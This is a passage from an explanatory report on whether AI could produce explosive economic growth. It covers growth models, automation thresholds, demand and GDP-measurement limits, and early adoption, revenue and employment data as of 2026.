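Crossing this threshold does not guarantee fast growth. An economy that automated everything with expensive machines could still have a ratio of 0.33 and grow by 3.3 percent. Growth of 15 or 30 percent requires machines that produce far more per dollar than today's capital does.

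### What an AI worker would have to cost

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put a price on this requirement. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy that invests both in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do one person's work. There is no technological progress in this calculation. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent if each AI worker costs no more than

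$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is again the saving rate. To estimate the actual cost, they take a best guess of how much computation a human brain performs and multiply it by the price of AI hardware. This gives about $15,000 per worker, which makes 30 percent growth possible with a saving rate of 20 percent, about what Western countries have saved in the past.

Rearranging the formula shows how much depends on that cost. The table keeps saving at 20 percent.

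| Cost of an AI system that replaces one worker | Growth before depreciation | Growth with 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 25% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 8% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 1% |

The estimate of $15,000 covers computing and electricity for software as efficient as the brain, but not a robot body. If the average AI worker also needed $35,000 of robotic equipment, growth would be the figure in the second row. Chips that become obsolete within a few years would lower growth further. The calculation also holds hardware prices constant, but they have fallen for decades, and growth would be higher if they kept falling. So two people could agree that AI can do every job and still disagree about growth by a factor of five, because they expect different costs.

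A threshold that depends on cost can also arrive with little warning. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines could in principle replace people from the beginning, but are at first too expensive. The cost of effective capital halves every two years. Until machines become cheaper than workers, nobody replaces workers with them, and output grows by 4.3 percent a year, with no sign in the growth statistics of the coming change. Afterwards, output grows by 45 percent a year.

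Growth jumps suddenly in Hanson's example partly because it treats all human work as alike. In practice, machines become cheaper than people at some tasks years before others, which spreads out the change. The example is therefore weaker evidence for a jump in a single year than for the possibility of much higher growth after the threshold.

Machines also have to be able to make more machines. Trammell and Korinek summarise a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people more easily in making ordinary goods than in making robots. If robot production still needs people, output rises only to a ceiling, and almost all income eventually goes to workers. The ceiling disappears only if a unit of robot work, used to make robots, yields more than one unit of new robot work. Otherwise it remains, even if the rest of the economy is highly automated.

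### Wages before and after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the route to this threshold. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation they require, and AI takes over harder tasks as computing power grows. AI eventually reaches every task if human work has a maximum complexity, but people always keep some tasks if it doesn't.

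*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's overview of the work, describes two of the scenarios as versions of the first case. In the baseline AGI scenario, AI can do everything within 20 years, and in the aggressive one within 5. The 18 percent growth in Cunningham's list comes from the baseline scenario. Both scenarios assume that full automation arrives, so they show what would follow from it but are not evidence that it will happen.

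Korinek and Suh find that, for a given amount of capital, wages first rise with automation and then fall. The production function from the discussion of bottlenecks reproduces this pattern. The table assumes an elasticity of 0.5, four units of capital and one unit of labour.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
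| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Up to about 55 percent, automation raises the wage by making workers scarcer relative to the machines that work alongside them. Beyond that, the wage falls because too many people compete for the remaining tasks. At 80 percent, a unit of labour produces no more than a unit of capital, and firms gain nothing from automating further. Someone who looked only at the first three rows would expect wages to keep rising.

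More capital can reverse the fall. If the capital stock doubles to eight units by the time automation reaches 80 percent, the wage is 2.8 instead of 1.0. Korinek describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation moves too fast, wages can decline even if AI never takes over every task.

### Growth at partial automation in Epoch AI's model

The table above has no dates, so it gives no growth rates. Epoch AI's *GATE* model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) gives growth rates, and it is apparently the source of the 30 percent forecast in Cunningham's list. The model connects three processes. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers" on each task. The extra output then pays for more investment.

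Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These figures surprised them because the model includes bottlenecks, with a default elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

The production function in the *GATE* paper implies a limit on how much partial automation can raise output. Suppose AI goes from doing no tasks to doing a given share of them in unlimited amounts, while ordinary capital stays the same. With the paper's default values, output can rise at most by the following multiples.

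| Share of tasks automated | Replaced workers move to other tasks | Replaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

At 30 percent automation, then, output can rise by at most 80 percent until businesses also add ordinary capital. At 20 percent growth a year, output would reach that limit in a little over three years. If the same automation took twenty years, it would add about 3 percent a year to output. The high growth rate that Potlogea and Ho report at 30 percent automation therefore applies to an economy passing through that stage very quickly. Automation at that level couldn't sustain such growth, and a forecaster who expects slower automation shouldn't use that rate.

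The speed comes from enormous investment by the model's single planner, who foresees the benefits of automation. In 2025, the planner would put $25 trillion into AI, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion that companies had committed to the Stargate data-centre project. They call the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to be right, and say they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower.

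They also ran the model with three changes that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. Growth is then 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. This version is more believable than the default, but investment in AI is still far higher in it than it is today.

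GATE leaves out important forces, some of which would lower its growth forecasts and some of which would raise them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, notes that software can replace people at every task in the simulations, although physical work would require robots. It also notes that technologies other than AI never improve in the model, which makes growth too low. A task is automated in the model once AI is capable of it, and companies need no time to reorganise before using AI. A forecaster who expects adoption to be slow and difficult could therefore accept the production function and still reject the growth rates.

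The growth rates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them, but the pattern in the table is less so. Raising automation from 30 to 40 percent increases the maximum possible output by 29 percent, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent triples the maximum. If AI automates tasks at a steady pace, its effect on growth will be larger later in the process.

That pattern applies to automation across the whole economy, but automating a single industry can have the opposite result because of Baumol's cost disease. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the economist Ben Jones on how much farming people have already automated. Farming employed most people in 1800 and now employs about 2 percent of Americans, yet economic growth did not become explosive, because workers who left farms moved into jobs that machines could not do.

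### Research that produces more research

Faster research could raise growth even if machines never took over every kind of work. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for the production of ideas:

new ideas per year = *θ* × *B*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

- ***B*** is the stock of existing ideas, measured by how productive they make workers.
- ***R*** is the number of researchers.
- ***θ*** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
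- ***φ*** (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A negative value means that ideas get harder to find.
- ***λ*** (lambda) describes the return to adding researchers. Below one, they increasingly duplicate each other's work.

Dividing by *B* gives the growth rate of ideas, *θ* × *B*^(*φ*−1) × *R*^*λ*. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows when *φ* is below one and accelerates when it is above one. In the most extensive study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that *φ* is about −2. At that value, the growth rate from the same number of researchers falls to an eighth each time the stock of ideas doubles. This fits the history of rich countries, which have employed many more researchers without growing faster.

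Because people can build AI researchers, AI strengthens the loop in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which ideas raise output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if each round raises output by a larger percentage than the one before.

Trammell and Korinek work out the condition for a simple economy in which new ideas come from production itself, machines do a share *a* of all tasks, and the elasticity between tasks is one. Growth accelerates without limit if

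*a* > (1 − *φ*) / (1 − *φ* + *λ*)

When *φ* is −2 and *λ* is 1, the threshold is 3/4. Below it, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. The table uses the paper's formula for that rate and assumes the labour force grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of tasks automated | Eventual growth of output |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1.2% a year |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 4.5% |
| 74% | 19.5% |
| Above 75% | Accelerates without limit |

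Raising automation from 35 to 60 percent adds less than one percentage point to growth. An economist who extended that trend would expect growth of roughly 2.5 percent at 75 percent automation. The exact threshold is unreliable because Bloom and colleagues did not estimate *φ* for this model. If the elasticity were below one, the tasks that people still do would slow the loop more and raise the threshold. The economy could also take many decades to approach the growth rates in the table.

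Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition for an economy in which AI can do all the work, including research. Let *r* be the eventual percentage rise in ideas from 1 percent more spending on research, and *β* the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital. Growth accelerates if

*r* + *β* > 1

If people can copy every factory, data centre and robot, doubling them doubles output, so *β* is 1. Based on Bloom's estimates, *r* is about 0.32. Doubling both capital and research eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. People can then invest 2.5 times as much, so the next doubling comes sooner. The condition still holds if shortages of land or energy reduce *β* to 0.7.

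This argument is strong because it allows for ideas getting much harder to find. Its weak point is the assumption that AI can do everything. It also relies on an estimate of *r* from a period when research grew slowly. If companies suddenly ran a million times as many AI researchers, many might duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. Epoch AI's research page, *Economic impact of AI*, lists a report on how limits to parallel work could delay a "technological singularity" even after AI has automated research.

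AI that improves only AI software is a separate case. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, the loop needs no new factories or data centres. Without their contribution, however, *r* has to exceed 1 on its own. The economy-wide value of 0.32 is far too low, but *r* may be different for software research. Many technologists effectively expect it to be above 1, at least for a while. Even if they are right and AI capability improves rapidly, GDP growth would still depend on what the improved AI could do outside the computer and how quickly people used it.

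### One model with growth from 2.4 to 15 percent

The model that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic reaches very high growth without crossing the threshold for the economy or for research. AI performs 4 percent of the economy's work by 2030 in the modest run, 12 percent in the substantial run and 30 percent in the extreme run. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, so AI's share of work can never exceed 62 percent.

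The 15.4 percent growth in the extreme run therefore reflects a rapid transition, as in GATE at partial automation. AI could at most roughly double its share of work after 2030. Growth would then have to fall back unless AI became much more productive at each task, took over physical work or greatly sped up research.

The three runs use the same economic model, but their results range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent because their inputs differ in both AI's capability and how much people use it. From the modest run to the extreme one, the share of tasks that AI can affect rises by a factor of 2.5, the share of cases in which people use it by 3, and the gain from each use by 2.7. The model multiplies these three inputs, so their product rises by a factor of 20, and use contributes the most. The extreme run also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for workers.

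Even the capability input partly measures use. Korinek and colleagues base its starting value on the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly, but they base its 2030 values on ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change in what is measured. The runs do not test how much economists would disagree if everyone assumed the same capability, because capability and use increase together in them.

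Investment also matters. The three runs assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price that firms pay to rent capital, rather than modeling saving directly. The paper also reports the extreme run with values other than 3 percent.

| Response of capital to a 1% higher rental price | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
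| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

The first and last rows assume the same AI and the same use of it, but GDP rises twice as much in the last row, and the average wage rises instead of falling. As in Korinek and Suh's model, workers do better when new capital arrives quickly enough for them to work with it.

Research adds little in these runs because, in the model, research spending in any given year is the same share of GDP with or without AI. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research spending also rises by 5 percent, and TFP growth from new ideas rises from 1.00 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. In the extreme run, the larger research budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but hardly any of that increase comes by 2030.

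The model also does not let new ideas improve AI. Korinek and colleagues choose the improvement in AI beforehand and write that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into that choice. The small research effect therefore reflects ordinary research over a few years and is not evidence against a feedback loop in AI development. The paper cites separate work by Korinek and others in which research does cause explosive growth.

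### How much the arguments for explosive growth establish

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine counterarguments to explosive growth and find none decisive. They think regulation could prevent such growth, but probably only with lasting cooperation between countries. They criticize many of the other objections for citing a limit without estimating when it would start to matter.

The complaint is fair for scarce resources. Suppose resources that nobody can expand, such as land, account for 5 percent of spending, and everything else becomes unlimited. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output could then grow twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5 but only about double at 0.2. Growth of 30 percent a year could last more than eleven years in the first case and less than three in the second. A fixed resource therefore still allows a period of explosive growth, but could make it very short.

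Erdil and Besiroglu are also right that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour. But the models' agreement is not independent evidence, because nearly all of them assume that output rises in proportion when capital and labour both increase. Economists have also tested them only on economies in which labour grew slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are applying the models far beyond the available evidence.

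They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Trammell and Korinek instead describe this estimate as a 50 percent chance of explosive growth if someone develops AGI this century. On that reading, there is also a 50 percent chance that AI able to do all human cognitive work would not raise growth tenfold. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report examined the same question, gave explosive growth only a 30 percent chance this century even if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

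## Demand and measurement: whether greater capacity becomes measured growth

Models of explosive growth usually assume that someone buys whatever the economy can produce and that GDP records the increase. Either assumption could fail even if AI could do every job.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that, in theory, growth could explode once machines replace workers. But they consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because they think it requires five things to be true at once.

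1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Someone has the income to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Even their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth, which they call highly uncertain and not a forecast, would double the economy in 14 to 18 years.

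Two of the five assumptions are about spending, which most growth models leave out. Both depend on more than what AI can do, so people who expect the same AI capabilities can still disagree about these assumptions.

### Goods that people want from a person

Customers may keep paying for human work after machines can do it. Alex Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and now hires more baristas per store. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the person is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and live performance.

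Unlike an ordinary bottleneck, this limit can remain after AI learns the task. For example, customers who go to a barber for the conversation might not switch to a robot, even if it cut hair flawlessly.

The effect on growth depends on how much people spend on services they want from a person. Suppose the output of these services grows by 1 percent a year, while the output of automated goods grows by 20 percent.

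| Share of spending on human-provided services | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 4.8% |

Growth therefore stays in double digits until a little over half of spending goes to human-provided services.

Imas expects their share to rise as people get richer. He cites the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Households in the top fifth of US incomes spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21 percent more.

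The experiment is weak evidence about nursing or childcare, where few customers care whether anyone else has the same thing. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth models, makes a broader objection in a comment on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet almost none of total spending goes to performers. Trammell attributes this to inventors continually creating other things to buy. If AI speeds up the invention of new products, those products could keep drawing money away from human services.

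Imas's claim is narrower than the one Trammell disputes. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. The relevant categories already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But "substantial" could mean 20 percent of spending or 60 percent, and the growth rates in the table are very different for the two.

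### Who has the income to buy the output

Imas examines the other spending assumption in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, which starts with an imaginary island. A hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners, who each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts, fish become cheap and everyone can be better off. When machines take over coconut picking too, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses.

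A small model adds numbers to the story. It assumes that firms produce only what people will buy, and that nobody invests:

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − *m*)

Basic spending is spending that doesn't depend on income, and *m* is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
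| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Fraction of extra income spent (*m*) | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Basic spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Basic spending rises only slightly because people want little more of the goods that AI has made cheap. Output falls by nearly half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

The island model is much too sensitive to be a forecast. With the same basic spending of 40, output would start to fall once labour's share dropped below 57 percent. At 45 percent, the share in the extreme run of Anthropic's model, output would be about 18 percent lower than before AI. GDP is almost a third higher in Anthropic's run, but that run leaves out any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. The island model has the opposite fault, because the owners' savings drop out of its economy.

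In standard theory, owners lend the money they don't spend, so interest rates fall and firms borrow more to invest. Prices also fall, so the remaining incomes buy more. Imas includes investment in a second version of the model, but interest rates can't fall below a set minimum. Investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. If investment can't rise that much, output falls to about 37.

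Models of explosive growth rely on the same high investment that Imas considers unrealistic. Once machines can supply labour, saving half of output would be enough for double-digit growth. Owners who save most of their income could therefore cause either a slump or a boom, depending on whether firms can find profitable uses for more machines. China has invested more than 40 percent of its output in most years since the mid-2000s, so very high investment is possible. But Chinese firms could expect to sell to customers abroad and to households at home that were growing richer.

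In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, which leaves a smaller consumer market. This could reduce the returns to AI innovation. Developers would then have less reason to improve AI, though the economy would not necessarily shrink.

So far AI has added to demand. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, credits AI spending with holding global growth near 3 percent (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). That spending goes largely to data centres and chips while most people still earn wages, so it does not show what would happen to demand if wages collapsed.

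### Negative growth from too little saving

Trammell and Korinek note that standard growth models also allow AI to reduce growth, even below zero. Seth Benzell and colleagues show one way this could happen in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarises. In their model, young people save part of their wages, and these savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. When software lasts longer, firms at first hire more programmers. Later they can reuse old software, so they need fewer programmers and wages fall. Young people then save less, and the stock of machines and buildings shrinks.

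In one simulation, better software raises national income by 7.8 percent, but income then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. Wages fall by 25 percent and the capital stock by 65 percent. The result depends on a low saving rate. When young people save 85 percent of their wages instead of 20 percent, better software leaves people permanently better off.

The island economy shrinks because owners save more than firms will invest. Benzell's shrinks because people save too little, and an economy could hardly have both problems at once. Each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond.

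Imas concludes that AI will probably not make GDP fall. GDP would fall only if almost everything were automated, people stopped finding new things to want, and governments did nothing. A government could, for example, set up a sovereign wealth fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's does, so that people without wages would have money to spend. But Imas thinks weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

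### What GDP omits

Because GDP values products at the prices people pay, it can miss most of the benefit of something free or very cheap. Suppose a tenant used to pay a lawyer $300 to check a lease, and AI now does it for free. If the tenant spends the $300 on something else and the lawyer finds equally well-paid work, GDP stays about the same, even though the tenant now has both the lease check and the other purchase. If ten more tenants who could never afford a lawyer also use the free service, their lease checks add nothing to GDP.

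A new drug can also add much less to GDP than it is worth to patients. If it sells for $10, it adds $10 per patient to GDP, even if each patient would have paid $50,000 for it. Economists call the other $49,990 consumer surplus. If the drug also replaces $2,000 of hospital care per patient, total medical spending falls.

Statisticians try to adjust for improvements in quality, but this is hard for services such as advice or diagnosis. AI itself is improving very quickly relative to its price. The paper that Clark describes puts US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending rose by about 140 percent a year, while computing capacity rose by more than 200 percent. Useful output grew even faster, because newer models do more with the same chips. Businesses also buy much of this output to make other products, so it counts toward GDP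 only through the value of what they sell.

Even when statisticians measure quantity and quality perfectly, the same percentage increase in a product's output adds less to GDP growth as the product's share of spending falls. This is because they use chain-weighting, in which they multiply each product's growth by its current share of spending, add up the results, and update the shares regularly. Using fixed old prices instead would give absurd results, such as computing dwarfing the rest of the economy at 1970s prices per transistor.

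Lighting's share of the economy has fallen a long way, but this is weak evidence that people stop buying more of something once it becomes cheap. Imas cites an estimate that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and argues that people did not want 40,000 times as much of it. A reader replied that consumption per person had risen about 13,000-fold. If so, real spending on light per person fell by only about two-thirds, and light's share of the economy shrank mainly because people became much richer.

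### The same progress recorded as 100 percent growth and as 1.5 percent

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, uses an example with two goods, here called clothes and holidays, to show how loosely GDP growth can follow productive capacity. A person's well-being is the quantity of holidays plus the natural logarithm of the quantity of clothes, so each extra set of clothes adds less well-being than the last, while every holiday adds the same amount.

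1. At first there are only clothes, and each person has one unit of them.
2. AI then automates production and makes holidays possible. Over 14 years, the economy becomes able to produce 67 times as much of either good. People keep one unit of clothes and use the rest of the capacity for 66 units of holidays, because a second unit of clothes is worth less to them than another holiday.
3. From then on, productivity in clothes doubles every year, and productivity in holidays stops rising. The price of clothes halves each year and people buy twice as many, so clothes remain 1/67 of spending.

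GDP in the third stage grows by 100 percent times 1/67, or about 1.5 percent a year. If nobody had invented holidays, clothes would be the whole economy and GDP would grow by 100 percent a year. The well-being formula allows a direct comparison of the two cases.

| | Clothes only | Clothes and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being after the first 14 years | 4.2 | 66 |
| Gain in well-being each year after that | 0.69 | 0.69 |
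| GDP growth each year after that | 100% | about 1.5% |

People are far better off with holidays, and their well-being then rises by the same amount each year in both cases. Yet GDP growth is more than sixty times as high without holidays. Two forecasters could agree on every quantity in the second column and still disagree about whether it describes a technological explosion or an ordinary year.

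In a reply to the post, Jess Riedel objects that growth slows because people no longer care much about having more clothes, not because of automation or the new good. This explanation is close to Baumol's cost disease. On this view, GDP correctly records that the extra clothes are worth little. Riedel expects fast growth after advanced AI as long as some people have unlimited wants, such as exploring other galaxies.

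The example shows that GDP can grow slowly despite extraordinary technology, but Trammell does not consider it a very strong reason to expect slow growth under full automation. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually raise growth above 10 percent, the fastest rate that East Asian economies sustained while catching up.

### Coyle on what the new capacity is for

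In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that economists study how AI could raise productivity but seldom ask what people would use the extra capacity for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting human needs, and a problem that technology has already solved no longer drives growth.

Coyle compares AI with printing and electricity. Scribes across Europe may have produced 50,000 manuscripts a year before Gutenberg, and within 50 years presses were producing millions of books. Printing is now 0.5 percent of the British economy, though a scribe in 1450 might have expected it to become the main source of economic growth. Electricity generation is about 2 percent of the economy. Coyle expects AI's share to similarly shrink as it becomes cheap, and value to move towards human relationships and trust.

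GDP could grow quickly even if AI's share of it stayed small. Electricity generation is 2 percent of GDP, but almost all other production uses electricity. If AI designs medicines and runs factories, the results will count in GDP as medicines and manufactured goods, however little anyone pays for the AI.

Coyle's question about needs is harder to answer. She compares growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century, when hundreds of millions of people lacked good housing, transport and household appliances. Most households in rich countries already have these. If the American economy grew tenfold in 15 years, a household that now spends $80,000 a year would spend about $800,000. Households that spend this much today buy large homes in desirable places and a lot of other people's time, and neither can increase tenfold for everyone. For households to spend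 that much, AI would have to supply new things they want about as much as those homes and services, such as many more years of good health. Coyle agrees that AI could greatly speed up discovery in health, materials and energy, and says its effect on growth will depend on how much the discoveries matter to people.

### Whether all five assumptions must hold

A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look very unlikely. If each of the five has an 80 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 3 percent.

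The five assumptions are linked. AI that automates research would probably also improve robots and make other work cheaper to automate, so success at automating research makes success at automating other work more likely. But replacing workers faster can also work against growth, because it gives governments less time to provide those workers with another income and raises the risk that the output goes unsold.

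Double-digit growth does not require every assumption to hold fully, either. Anthropic's extreme run produces it even though people still do most of the work and research adds almost nothing, but the run assumes that people buy the output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise finds that rapid but partial automation could produce a short surge. In the earlier example, growth stays above 10 percent even when half of spending goes to human services. A cyberattack that cost the economy 2 percent of a year's output would reduce growth from 15 percent to about 13 percent. Repairing the damage would also add to GDP, because GDP measures production rather than wealth.

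Modest shortfalls in several assumptions can together remove most of the growth. Suppose growth would be 20 percent if all five assumptions held completely, but each falls short by enough to remove a fifth of the remaining growth. Growth would then be 6.6 percent, not far above Moll and Imas's baseline.

The strength of their argument depends on how long the growth has to last. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll bets against even one year of 15 percent growth per person by the end of 2033. But a single year is the easier case for the optimists, because a burst of automation and data-centre construction could produce it before spending had time to shift. Sustaining double-digit growth for a decade or more would require new work to automate, new things people want to buy, and some source of income for people whose wages had disappeared.

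## What adoption, jobs and productivity data show so far

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, the American economy is growing at an ordinary rate. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found a boom in data-centre construction and rapidly growing use of AI, but only small effects on jobs and productivity. They think most of the transition still lies ahead. Data released since then show more AI use and investment, and new studies have found clearer effects on hiring.

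Ordinary growth supports the friction-heavy view less than it seems to, because few capability-first forecasts included much extra growth by 2026 either. Even in Anthropic's extreme run, most of the gain comes shortly before 2030.

### Many users and few hours

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and by late 2025 about 10 percent did. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17 percent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

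*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Comparisons with later months may be unreliable because on 19 October the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order.

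A year earlier, the same survey seemed to show adoption stalling. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, which introduces a poll of economists, cited an estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11 percent, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. Use has since risen at firms of every size. The dip was weak evidence of slow adoption because it reflected only a few months of answers to a narrow question.

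If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by about 7 percentage points every eleven months, it will reach half by the end of 2029. That would be fast by historical standards, but a firm that drafts one email with AI counts the same in this measure as one that runs its accounts with it.

Individual workers show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which nearly half of US workers use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds use AI regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Although 69 percent of their firms use AI, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026)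 also found widespread but light use at US firms. Executives there report higher productivity, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive.

Current models can do far more than this use suggests. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a task would take a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds that a time horizon shows what is technically feasible but leaves out the cost of fitting a system into a firm.

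The spread of occasional use fits both views, since someone can try a chatbot without reorganising anything. The friction-heavy view predicts shallow use, but the survey's timing limits how strongly its results support that view. If the time horizon grew steadily between METR's two figures, it passed a full working day only in the spring of 2026, after Yotzov and colleagues had published their survey. The executives were mostly describing the use of assistants, whereas capability-first forecasts depend on systems that work alone. Asking the same firms the same question about hours in 2027 would be a much better test.

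The executives' forecasts are closer to the friction-heavy view. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast works out to about half a point of growth a year, which is well above Acemoglu's forecast but far too little for double-digit growth. Executives know their own plans, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

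### What buyers pay

Revenue gives heavy users more weight than surveys do, because a firm that runs AI all day pays more than one that opens a chatbot twice a week. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion of annualised revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year) at OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July.

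That amount is about 0.3 percent of US GDP and less than 1 percent of what American employers spend on pay and benefits, and some of the customers are abroad. But revenue can greatly understate how much work AI does. If AI does a task for a tenth of what a worker would cost, $100 billion buys work that would have cost $1 trillion. The price of a given level of performance also keeps falling, so use can grow much faster than revenue.

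AI revenue reflects what buyers expect to gain, which may be more than they actually gain. In a Danish survey of firms that use AI, about half said AI had not yet been profitable.

Revenue growth is better evidence for the capability-first view than user numbers are, because customers rarely keep spending more on something they barely use. Current revenue is still consistent with either view. If revenue doubled every year until July 2030, it would reach $1.6 trillion, about 5 percent of today's US GDP, which would be strong evidence of deep use. If it levelled off at two or three times today's figure while models kept improving, that would suggest buyers had run out of uses they could easily adopt, unless falling prices were offsetting growth in use.

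### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who first published in August 2025 and updated their findings a year later. They use records from ADP, a payroll-processing company. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment by age within each group. To measure exposure, they use task ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which many growth forecasts also use.

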